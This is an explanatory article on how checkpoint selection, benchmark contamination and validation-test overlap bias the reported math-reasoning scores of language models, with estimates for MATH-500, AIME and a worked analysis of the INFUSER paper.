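# Checkpoint selection and benchmark contamination in math and reasoning evaluations

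## The benchmarks, the data splits and the ways a score can be biased

Checkpoint selection means choosing which saved version of a language model to keep from a training run. Benchmark contamination means that a model's training data contains test problems or their answers. Either can make a model look better at mathematics than it is. A benchmark here is a fixed set of problems whose answers a program can check, and a model's accuracy is the share it gets right. Researchers compare training methods by accuracy, and the differences they report are often only a few percentage points (pp), so a bias of 2 or 3 pp can decide which method appears better.

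### Splits, checkpoints and candidates

Machine-learning researchers divide problems into sets by how they use them. They use training data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They use a validation set to make choices during development, such as how long to train. Test data should influence neither the weights nor these choices, so that the test score estimates accuracy on problems the model has never seen. For example, *KACE* (2026), a paper on building a store of notes that help a model with mathematics, tests on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and uses 90 problems from earlier AIME contests, 45 for training and 45 for validation. Most papers on mathematical reasoning use several public benchmarks as test data. A paper's reported suite is the set of benchmarks whose scores it gives as its results.

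Each training step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of problems. At regular intervals, the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Accuracy does not rise steadily from one checkpoint to the next, and it can fall late in a run, so researchers often choose the best from a set of saved checkpoints, called candidates.

A single training run can produce many candidate checkpoints. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trains small student models with guidance from a larger teacher, considers the checkpoints from every 20th step and the final step. One pass over its training data takes 139 steps, which gives seven candidates. In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 314 steps and a 7-billion-parameter model for 628. At the same 20-step spacing, those runs would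 yield 16 and 32 candidates. Ten to thirty is therefore a fair working estimate for a single run, and trying other learning rates would add more.

### Two ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce written solutions, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The solutions may come from people or from a stronger model, and some may be wrong.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions. A program extracts each final answer, compares it with the known one, and rewards the solution if they match. The training update then makes rewarded solutions more likely. Shim and colleagues, who also reward brevity, sampled 16 solutions to each of about 40,000 competition problems.

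RLVR requires many problems with checkable answers, and old mathematics contests are the obvious source. Benchmarks also come from these contests. Shim and colleagues trained on a set that includes AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, so they tested only on the 2024 and 2025 contests.

### One answer or many

A language model normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The cheapest way to score it is to take one answer per problem, often with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The alternative is avg@k, accuracy averaged over k sampled answers to each problem. With n problems, and cᵢ correct answers out of k on problem i,

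avg@k = (1/n) × Σ (cᵢ / k).

If a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score from one answer per problem has a standard deviation of about 9.1 pp, so two evaluations of the same weights could easily differ by ten points. With 32 answers per problem, the standard deviation drops to 1.6 pp. Scores on real benchmarks vary less, because models nearly always solve or nearly always miss most problems. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on how laboratories test models, Lambert reports standard deviations measured over repeated runs of 14 models: 0.54 points for AIME 2024 at avg@32 and 0.25 for MATH, the dataset behind MATH-500. Averaging more answers per problem reduces this variation, but 30 problems are still a small sample of those a contest could have included.

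A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. On a problem the model solves half the time, pass@3 is 87.5%, while the expected avg@3 is 50%. Some papers use "pass@1" to mean the score from one greedy answer, and others use it for an average over many samples. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) uses both approaches, with 32 samples per problem on the small contests and a single greedy answer on MATH-500. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, draws 16 samples per problem on MATH-500, so its score there is based on 8,000 answers, compared with 500 for *Self-Evolve With a Reference*.

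### Where MATH-500 comes from

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the parent dataset, MATH, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They assembled its 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. Every problem has a worked solution and a final answer in a standard format, which makes automatic marking possible. The best models of the time scored between 3% and 7%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 of 20 sampled problems right. Hendrycks and colleagues also noted that many of the problems were available on a public web forum.

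MATH-500 came two years later, as a by-product of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The team at OpenAI was training a model to judge each step of a solution, and paid people to label steps as right or wrong. As the project grew, they were collecting labels on several solutions to the same training problem and began to worry about overfitting to MATH's 7,500 training problems. So they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept the remaining 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation. Those 500 closely match the full test set in subject and difficulty.

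The 4,500 problems are still labelled "test" in the original dataset, so researchers looking for spare problems are likely to consider them, but they can't be assumed to be unseen. OpenAI published PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on solutions to 12,000 problems, and any later model may have trained on it or on a collection that includes data from it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* flagged 1,304 of the 4,500 as contaminated, nearly all of them through one popular RLVR training set.

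Setting the 500 problems aside did not make them secret. Shim and colleagues describe MATH-500 as "leakage-free", but this is true only with respect to PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues were more cautious about their own test set. They knew that people discussed MATH problems online and removed matching text from the mathematical data they added to pretraining, but they made no strong guarantee because text matching can miss reworded problems.

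### The usual suite and how much room is left

Papers seldom report MATH-500 alone. The table lists the benchmarks most often reported with it and how many points one problem is worth in each, if the model answers every problem once.

| Benchmark | Problems | Worth of one problem | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 pp | High-school competition problems |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 pp | Harder contest, integer answers |
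| AIME 2025 | 30 | 3.3 pp | Same format, a year later |
| AMC 2023 | 40 or 83 | 2.5 or 1.2 pp | American Mathematics Competitions |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 pp | Undergraduate science and mathematics from MIT courses |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 or 675 | 0.15 pp | Olympiad-level problems in English, text only |

The two counts for AMC 2023 probably come from two different sets. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) lists 42 problems for AMC 2022 and 40 for AMC 2023, so a paper that lists 83 under the 2023 name is most likely using both years. Readers can sometimes identify the set from the scores. Every AMC score in *ALPHAONE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a multiple of 2.5 points, as expected with 40 problems.

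Many papers then average the benchmarks with equal weight, which gives the small ones disproportionate influence. In a six-benchmark suite like the one in the table, the two AIME contests supply only 60 of roughly 1,550 to 1,600 problems but make up a third of the average.

The strongest models have nearly exhausted MATH-500. GPT-5 leads the *MATH-500 Benchmark* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, with 99.4%, or three wrong answers out of 500. Vals AI, another evaluation company, has retired the test. Its archived page, *MATH 500* (2026), lists Gemini 3 Pro first at 96.4% and GPT-5 at 96.0%. The two GPT-5 scores differ by more than three points, which is reason for some suspicion. Vals AI describes drawing its own 500 problems from MATH, so the questions may differ, and the model settings may too.

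The choice of answer checker can affect a score as much. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 and found a gap of 10.8 points with one checker and 0.8 with another. Scores on newer contests also approach the maximum quickly. GPT-5.2 has reached 99.0% on Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark*.

MATH-500 is still used in research on smaller open models, which have room to improve on it. Zhang and colleagues measured 79.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 87.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) uses the benchmark to check that RLVR on other problems has not damaged a model's existing skill. MATH-500 is also used outside training research. For *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) needed problems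 on which models make reasoning mistakes, and MATH-500 was one of their four sources. In training research on smaller models, researchers train many checkpoints and compare methods that differ by a few points, so the biases matter more there than on a leaderboard of finished products.

### Three separate faults

**Training contamination** means that benchmark problems or answers, exact or reworded, are in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 70% of unseen problems at the level of MATH-500, but 50 of the 500 were in its training data and it now gets all of those right. Its expected score is (50 + 0.7 × 450) / 500, or 73%. The extra three points come from memorization, which is stored in the weights and so affects every checkpoint saved after the model learned those problems. Researchers commonly check for contamination by n-gram overlap, which counts runs of n consecutive words that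 two texts share. This method can miss a semantic duplicate, a problem that is essentially the same but uses different words, numbers or language.

**Reporting the score used for selection** can bias a result even when no test data has leaked into training. If 20 candidate checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, their scores on MATH-500 might range from 68% to 72% by chance. A researcher who keeps the top one and reports 72% overstates its accuracy by 2 percentage points (pp). This is an example of the winner's curse, in which the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. The selection bias is the amount by which a score overstates true accuracy because it guided the choice. Its size depends on the number of candidates and how noisy their scores are. A related measure, same-item optimism, is the gain over the starting model on the problems used for selection minus the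 gain on unseen problems. If those gains are 6 pp and 4 pp, the same-item optimism is 2 pp.

**Validation–test overlap** lets the same luck affect the score indirectly. A researcher who avoids selecting on MATH-500 might instead draw 500 validation problems at random from the 5,000 in MATH's original test split. On average, 50 of them will also be in MATH-500, so the researcher will choose the checkpoint partly for doing well on a tenth of the supposedly unseen benchmark. Benchmarks with different names can also share problems. MATH contains old AIME problems, and *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) notes that some problems in miniF2F, a benchmark for formal proof, come from MATH.

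These biases can occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others. Removing test problems from the training data does not correct the bias from choosing whichever of 20 checkpoints happened to score best. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set does not help if the model has memorised a test problem.

A public benchmark can still legitimately serve as a validation set. *OPDArena* (2026), a study of what models learn and forget during distillation, lists MATH-500, AMC 2023, both AIME contests and another competition as validation data. Researchers may even select a checkpoint on MATH-500 and report the resulting score, provided they label it a validation score and leave it out of any average of test results. Presenting it as accuracy on unseen problems would be wrong.

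Readers often cannot tell whether a benchmark was held out or used to steer development. Lambert observes that no laboratory discloses this for the public benchmarks it uses. Research papers can make the separation clear, as *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* does. Its selection rule uses only a validation set of 500 screened MATH problems and 153 problems from four public 2025 competitions, not the six benchmarks in its results.

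## How picking the best checkpoint raises its score

A benchmark score is a checkpoint's true accuracy plus noise. True accuracy is the share of problems it would solve if tested on every problem the benchmark could have included. The noise comes from luck in which problems were included and which answers the checkpoint sampled. If a researcher picks a checkpoint before seeing any scores, good and bad luck cancel on average, so the score is unbiased. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score favors checkpoints that had good luck, so that score tends to overstate true accuracy.

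Picking the higher-scoring of two equally accurate checkpoints raises the expected score. Suppose both have a true accuracy of 70%, and each scores either 68% or 72%, independently and with equal probability. The higher score is 68% only when both checkpoints score 68%, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 72%, so the higher score averages 71%, one point above their true accuracy.

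### The expected maximum

Now take K candidates with the same true accuracy a, and write the score of candidate i as a + zᵢ, where zᵢ is its noise. The highest score is a plus the largest of the noise terms, so the bias is the average size of that largest term. If the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard error SE, then

bias = e(K) × SE,

where e(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral, which for the maximum becomes

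e(K) = K ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x)^(K−1) is the probability that the other K−1 draws all fall below x. The values are 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Most of the increase comes from the first few candidates, and doubling from 20 to 40 adds only about 0.3. A common shortcut, √(2 ln K), is too high at these sizes, giving 2.45 for 20 candidates. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the right value is 1.03.

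The bias also depends on the standard error of the score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the n problems of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population. With one answer per problem and accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model at 80% on MATH-500, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 pp. Twenty independent candidates would give a bias of 1.87 standard errors, about 3.3 pp, so a researcher whose checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80% should expect the best to score a little over 83%.

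The bias is much larger on a 30-problem AIME. At 30% accuracy the standard error is 8.4 pp, and the best of 20 independent candidates would score about 15.6 pp too high, or nearly five extra problems. The table gives the bias for other numbers of candidates, and the smaller bias when candidates tend to fail on the same problems (a correlation of 0.8).

| Candidates | e(K) | MATH-500 at 80%, independent | MATH-500, correlation 0.8 | AIME at 30%, independent | AIME, correlation 0.8 |
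|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 pp | 0.9 pp | 9.7 pp | 4.4 pp |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 pp | 1.2 pp | 12.9 pp | 5.8 pp |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.3 pp | 1.5 pp | 15.6 pp | 7.0 pp |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.7 pp | 1.6 pp | 17.1 pp | 7.6 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 pp | 2.0 pp | 21.0 pp | 9.4 pp |

The normal approximation can be unreliable with only 30 problems. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows how it can fail on a 15-problem AIME exam, where some of the usual error bars shrink to zero width and others extend beyond the possible range of scores. The approximation is accurate enough for the AIME example above, where an exact binomial calculation for 20 independent candidates gives 16.1 pp.

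The normal model does much worse when there are few problems and accuracy is very high. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tested it on groups of eight small classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, scoring each on its own eight items. The model predicted a bias of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual bias was 2.1 to 2.4 points. Scores can't go above 100%, so luck could raise these only slightly.

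### Checkpoints that fail on the same problems

Figures that assume independent checkpoints overstate the increase for checkpoints from one run. Two checkpoints saved 20 steps apart have nearly the same weights and mostly solve and miss the same problems. If the problems in MATH-500 happen to be easy, all the checkpoints' scores rise together, which gives none of them an advantage over the others.

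To put this into the formula, split each checkpoint's noise into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. Hu and Tang use the same split in their model of selection. The shared part drops out of every comparison between candidates, so only the candidate's own part can decide the winner. If the correlation between any two candidates' scores is ρ, the own part makes up 1 − ρ of the variance, and

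bias = e(K) × √(1 − ρ) × SE.

With ρ = 0.8, √(1 − ρ) is about 0.45. On MATH-500, this reduces the noise that affects selection from 1.8 to 0.8 pp, and the bias from picking the best of 20 candidates from 3.3 to about 1.5 pp. On the AIME, the bias falls from 15.6 to 7.0 pp, which is still about two problems out of 30.

At a correlation of 0.8, two checkpoints miss mostly the same problems. If both score 80%, each misses 100 of the 500 problems, and on average they have 84 of those misses in common. If their failures were unrelated, the average would be only 20.

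In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their results. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among models from a large hyperparameter search, which are more like checkpoints.

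*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb, based on many pairs of language models, that the difference between two models' scores has about the same variance as one score alone. This implies a correlation of 0.5, and a bias of 2.4 pp in the MATH-500 example. Checkpoints of one run should be more alike than Wang's pairs, which would raise the correlation and lower the bias. But when answers are sampled at random, even two evaluations of the same weights disagree on some problems, which limits the correlation. The bias for 20 equally good checkpoints is therefore probably around 1 to 2.5 pp. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured a same-item optimism of 1.29 pp in real fine-tuning runs with 10, 11 or 31 candidates.

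Correlation between checkpoints' scores reduces the bias but leaves the error bar on the reported score almost as wide as before. With ρ = 0.8, the noise shared by all checkpoints still has a standard error of 1.6 pp. This noise is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so it adds uncertainty but no bias.

### Lucky answers and lucky problems

Noise has two sources, and avg@k reduces only one of them. Miller writes the variance of a score as

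(variance between problems + average variance within a problem) / n.

The variance between problems arises because some problems are easier for the model than others, and another draw of problems would have had a different mix. The variance within a problem comes from sampling the answers. Averaging k answers per problem divides the within-problem term by k but doesn't change the between-problem term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems. Compared with one answer per problem, two answers cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

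How much averaging helps on the AIME therefore depends on how a model's chance of success varies across problems. If a model that scores 30% has a 30% chance on every problem, averaging 32 answers per problem reduces the standard error from 8.4 to 1.5 percentage points. If it always solves nine problems and never solves the other 21, the standard error stays at 8.4 points. Real models fall in between. Lambert's small standard deviations for repeated runs reflect only the randomness in sampling answers.

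The noise that matters depends on what the score is meant to show. Wang gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions, where only the noise from sampled answers matters if the aim is to do well on those questions. Most benchmark scores are meant as evidence of a broader ability, so the noise from the choice of problems matters too.

The MATH-500 example can show the difference in numbers. Wang found that, for differences between models on MATH-500, the standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half of that due to sampled answers. Take it as exactly half, so that sampling supplies four fifths of the variance that decides between checkpoints. With 20 equally good candidates and a correlation of 0.8 for single answers, the winner's score is too high by these amounts:

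| Answers per problem | As a claim about these 500 problems | As a claim about mathematical ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 16 | 0.15 pp | 0.75 pp |

Sampling sixteen answers per problem nearly removes the bias in the narrow claim, about these 500 problems, but only halves it in the broad claim, about ability. Even unlimited answers would leave a bias of about 0.7 percentage points in the broad claim, because some checkpoints happen to suit these 500 problems better than they would suit another 500. Greedy decoding has no sampling noise, so the winner's score is correct for these 500 problems and biased only as a measure of ability.

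Researchers can easily miss the noise from the choice of problems, because it doesn't show up when they evaluate again on the same problems. Wang notes that a plot of accuracy against training step uses the same questions at every point. The curve can be smooth and still be well above or below the model's true ability.

More problems reduce both kinds of noise. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the winner's curse on leaderboards, proves that among equally good models the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems. A set of 2,000 problems would have half the bias of MATH-500. The paper also points out that keeping a benchmark private doesn't remove the bias, since it comes from sampling noise.

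### When some checkpoints really are better

So far all the candidates have been equally good. If they truly differ, part of the winner's lead is real and the bias is smaller. Let σ be the standard deviation of each checkpoint's own noise and s the standard deviation of true accuracy across candidates. In Hu and Tang's model, where true accuracies are also normally distributed, the winner's score exceeds its own true accuracy by an average of

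e(K) × σ² / √(σ² + s²).

If the candidates all have the same true accuracy (s = 0), this reduces to the earlier formula. In the MATH-500 example, σ is 0.8 pp. If s is also 0.8 pp, the bias for 20 candidates falls from 1.5 to 1.1 pp, and half of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is real. If s is 1.6 pp, the bias falls to 0.7 pp, and four fifths of the lead is real.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured this effect with real MATH-500 data. They compared eight settings of one 7-billion-parameter model, using greedy or random decoding, with or without worked examples in the prompt, and with or without step-by-step reasoning. They treated each setting's score on all 500 problems as its true accuracy, then repeatedly drew 64 problems at random and picked the setting that scored highest on them. If all eight had been equally good, noise of the same size would have raised the top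 score by 4.8 points. Because they differed, the winner's score was only 2.1 points above its true accuracy. The winner was not always the best setting, so its true accuracy was on average 0.9 points below the best available.

Selection bias is thus largest when the candidates are nearly equal in true accuracy, so the choice between them matters little. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the same pattern in randomized experiments, where the bias is largest with near-ties, small samples and heavy noise, and fades as the true gap grows. In a training run, near-ties are most likely once accuracy has levelled off. Early checkpoints that are ten points worse have almost no chance of scoring highest on MATH-500, so they hardly add to the effective K. If ten of 20 candidates are that weak, the bias is close to what it would be with only the other ten.

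### Counting every choice

K is the number of options a researcher compared on the same problems, which often include more than saved checkpoints. *GeNeX* (Pintelas and Livieris, 2026), a paper on image classifiers, counts N training runs with q checkpoints each as N × q looks at the validation set. Five learning rates with 20 checkpoints each make 100 candidates, even if a paper mentions only the winning run. In the table above, going from 20 to 100 candidates raises the MATH-500 bias from 1.5 to 2.0 pp at the same correlation. The real increase is probably larger, because checkpoints from different runs have less correlated scores than neighbouring checkpoints in one run.

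Picking the best of several random seeds also inflates the score. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data. The bias is greatest when candidates are nearly equal, as seeds are expected to be. Viakhirev and colleagues' tests included 16 seeds of one small image classifier. The seeds differed slightly in true accuracy, but most of the best seed's apparent gain was luck.

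Choosing prompts by their benchmark scores adds candidates in the same way. Hu and Tang had language models write four new versions of their own instructions in each round, and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of problems. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on unseen problems when the set had 16 problems, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

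In such a loop, each new candidate depends on earlier scores, as it does when a researcher looks at the MATH-500 results, changes the reward and trains again. The formula for K doesn't cover either case. Mania and colleagues compare the theoretical limits on the error, which grows roughly as √(log K / n) for K models fixed in advance but can be as high as √(K / n), a far larger value, when a researcher exploits earlier scores. Popular image benchmarks have shown much less overfitting than this worst case allows, and Mania and colleagues argue that this is partly because the models are similar to one another.

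### Earlier work on reusing validation data

Statisticians knew of this problem long before language models. In cross-validation, a researcher splits a dataset into parts and tests on each part after training on the others. In 1974 Stone described a "double cross", in which one round of cross-validation chooses the model and a separate outer round measures its accuracy. In 2002 Ambroise and McLachlan found a similar bias in studies that classified tissue samples by gene activity, where researchers had used all the data to choose the genes before testing. In 2006 Varma and Simon showed that the lowest cross-validation error found while tuning a model is too optimistic an estimate of its error on new data.

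*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) is the standard reference in machine learning. It studies small classifiers whose hyperparameters (settings that training doesn't adjust) have to be tuned. In one experiment, Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on each of 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps of tuning and then began to rise, as the tuning started to fit chance patterns in the sample.

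They then measured the bias on 13 standard datasets by comparing two procedures. In the first, they chose the hyperparameters once, using all the data, and then ran cross-validation. In the second, they chose them again in each round of cross-validation, without using the data held out for testing. The first procedure gave lower error rates on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, even though there were only two hyperparameters to tune. On many of the datasets, the bias was about as large as the usual difference between competing algorithms.

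Cawley and Talbot also found that selection can produce a worse model as well as an inflated score. They compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version that had a separate hyperparameter for every input. The flexible version could do everything the simple one could, and it had a better selection score on most datasets. But it was significantly more accurate on test data for only one of the 13 datasets, because the extra hyperparameters gave the tuning more ways to fit noise.

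## What overlap between the validation set and the reported benchmarks does to each score

Suppose a researcher keeps whichever of 20 checkpoints scores highest on MATH-500, then reports its scores on six benchmarks: MATH-500, both AIME contests, AMC 2023, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. With equally good checkpoints, a correlation of 0.8 and one answer per problem, the MATH-500 score will be about 1.5 pp too high. This choice does not bias the other five scores, provided those benchmarks share no problems with MATH-500. The six-benchmark average is therefore 0.25 pp too high, a sixth of the MATH-500 bias.

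The selected checkpoint probably got a few MATH-500 problems right that it would usually miss, but that luck doesn't carry over to the AIME. If the checkpoint is also better at mathematics than the other candidates, its AIME score should be higher too, and that part of the increase is real.

A score without selection bias can still be far from the true value. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and tested several rules for choosing a checkpoint. One rule used held-out problems of the same kind, and the checkpoints it chose averaged 52.5% on AMC 2023 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

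Choosing a checkpoint on MATH-500 can also weaken a claim about transfer, even if it doesn't bias the reported score. Suppose a researcher trains a model on physics problems and cites its AMC 2023 score as evidence that the skill transfers to competition mathematics. That score may be a fair estimate of the chosen checkpoint's accuracy. But the researcher chose that checkpoint because it did well on 500 competition problems with known answers. Someone without those problems would have had to choose another way, and might have ended up with a checkpoint that transfers less well.

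A test unlike those used to select the checkpoint gives better evidence of transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single mathematics problem. They chose the checkpoint by its average score on the same six mathematics benchmarks, then tested it on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Training on the one problem raised accuracy on the easier part of ARC from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on 1,209 problems instead lowered it to 42.2%. The choice of checkpoint could have inflated the six mathematics scores, but not the ARC scores.

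### When the validation set contains part of a benchmark

Often a validation set contains only some of a benchmark's problems. Suppose the winner's validation score is too high by b on average. If every validation problem is equally noisy, each contributes equally to that excess, so the winner's expected result on any one of them is b above its true accuracy. Now take a benchmark with n problems, s of which are also in the validation set. The expected excess is b on those s problems and zero on the rest, so over the whole benchmark

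bias = (s / n) × b.

The bias equals the share of the benchmark that lies in the validation set times the inflation of the validation score. A validation set of 500 problems drawn at random from MATH's original test split contains about a tenth of MATH-500, so an inflation of 1.5 pp adds about 0.15 pp to the MATH-500 score.

The share is the fraction of the benchmark's problems that appear in the validation set, even if they make up little of that set. If a 2,000-problem validation set includes all 30 problems of an AIME, they are only 1.5% of the set, but the AIME score is inflated by the full b. That inflation is still much smaller than it would be if the checkpoint had been selected on the AIME alone.

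The rule assumes that all problems count equally and are equally noisy. If the noise varies between problems, the excess on each one is b times the ratio of that problem's variance to the average variance. The excess is therefore largest on problems that some checkpoints solve and others miss, and small on those that nearly every checkpoint solves or nearly every checkpoint misses.

It also assumes that luck on one problem is independent of luck on the next, which is not true of reworded copies. A checkpoint that happens to do well on one version of a problem will probably do well on the other, so a count of exact matches can understate the overlap. Rewording can be common in training data. Chang and colleagues used 313 validation examples for MATH, which came from 229 original questions. They kept all versions of a question together when splitting the data into training and validation sets.

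Finally, the rule assumes that the reported score comes from the same answers that were used to choose the checkpoint. If the researcher samples new answers for the final evaluation, the score no longer benefits from the winner's lucky guesses, and only the bias from the choice of problems remains. If sampled answers account for four fifths of the variance that decides between checkpoints, as in the earlier MATH-500 example, new answers remove four fifths of the bias. They remove all of it if the claim is only about accuracy on these exact problems. Greedy decoding produces the same answers each time, so a second evaluation does not reduce the bias.

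### A worked case: INFUSER

In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe their validation set in enough detail to apply the rule. They train two copies of a language model together. One writes questions based on textbook passages, and the other learns by answering them. Each run lasts 100 iterations and saves a checkpoint every five, which gives 20 candidates. Chen and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 2,000 validation questions and evaluate only that one on the reported benchmarks.

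The 2,000 validation questions come from the reported benchmarks. They include all 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, all 93 problems in the paper's set from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Another 275 come from MATH-500, and 275 from the mathematics and physics parts of OlympiadBench. The rest come from a medical test, MedXpertQA, and three large reasoning tests, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH). Chen and colleagues deliberately left out the coding benchmarks and MedQA, a second medical test.

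The overlap is slight for the large tests. *Selection Is Not Learning* (2026), which uses the same three reasoning tests, lists 26,529 questions for SuperGPQA, 12,032 for MMLU-Pro and 4,520 for BBEH. An overlap of about 275 questions per test is therefore 1%, 2% and 6% of the questions, respectively.

Choosing among 20 candidates inflates the validation score by an estimated 0.9 pp. The 8-billion-parameter model's reported results imply an accuracy of about 40% on this mix of questions. With one answer per question, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 2,000), or 1.1 pp. The correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints reduces the noise that can affect the choice to 0.49 pp. Multiplying this by 1.87, the expected maximum for 20 candidates in standard deviations, gives the 0.9 pp.

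INFUSER's reported scores come from a separate evaluation with randomly sampled answers, so most of that inflation should disappear. The table gives the bias with and without this correction, next to the 8-billion-parameter model's gain over its base model. The last column gives the model's lead over the better of R-Zero and AZR, two competing methods that Chen and colleagues trained and tested themselves. All figures except the shares are in percentage points.

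| Benchmark | Share in validation set | Bias, same answers | Bias, fresh answers | Gain over base model | Lead over better rerun method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.7 | −0.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 100% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| HMMT | 100% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 100% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| MATH-500 | 55% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | about 30% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
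| MedXpertQA | 11% | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| BBEH | 6% | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| SuperGPQA | 1% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| MedQA | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Coding (average of two) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

The estimates depend on the assumed correlation. If it were 0.5, the validation score would be inflated by 1.4 pp, but with fresh answers the bias on a fully included benchmark would fall to about 0.3 pp. Some of the estimates are probably too high. The early checkpoints are worse than the later ones, so fewer than 20 candidates had a real chance of being selected. The model also solves only 7% of HMMT problems, which makes them less noisy than average, so even with reused answers the HMMT bias would be nearer 0.3 pp than 0.9 pp. It seems safe to conclude that the bias is under 1 pp on every benchmark.

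That is small compared with most of the gains over the base model. INFUSER's largest leads over rival methods are on SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, which barely overlap with the validation set, and it trails AZR on AIME 2024, which is entirely included in the validation set. Subject matter may explain part of this pattern, since Chen and colleagues used SuperGPQA science questions to steer the training.

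Differences between training runs are a larger problem than this bias, which is at most about 0.6 points on the average of six mathematics and physics benchmarks. INFUSER leads AZR by 1.2 points on that average, but its three runs have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the standard error of their mean is about 1.6. The checkpoint selected on the validation set was iteration 95 in two of the runs and iteration 55 in the third, which averaged more than four points below the others. Chen and colleagues attribute the third run's low score to its having settled into short answers.

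The benchmarks may have been used to choose learning rates as well as checkpoints. Chen and colleagues tried four learning rates for the question-writing model and plotted the mean accuracy for each over 14 benchmarks, including coding and MedQA. Their main results use the best rate for each model size, and they present this comparison as a justification of those rates. If it also guided the choice, the coding and MedQA scores have some selection bias too, and the actual number of candidates was higher than 20.

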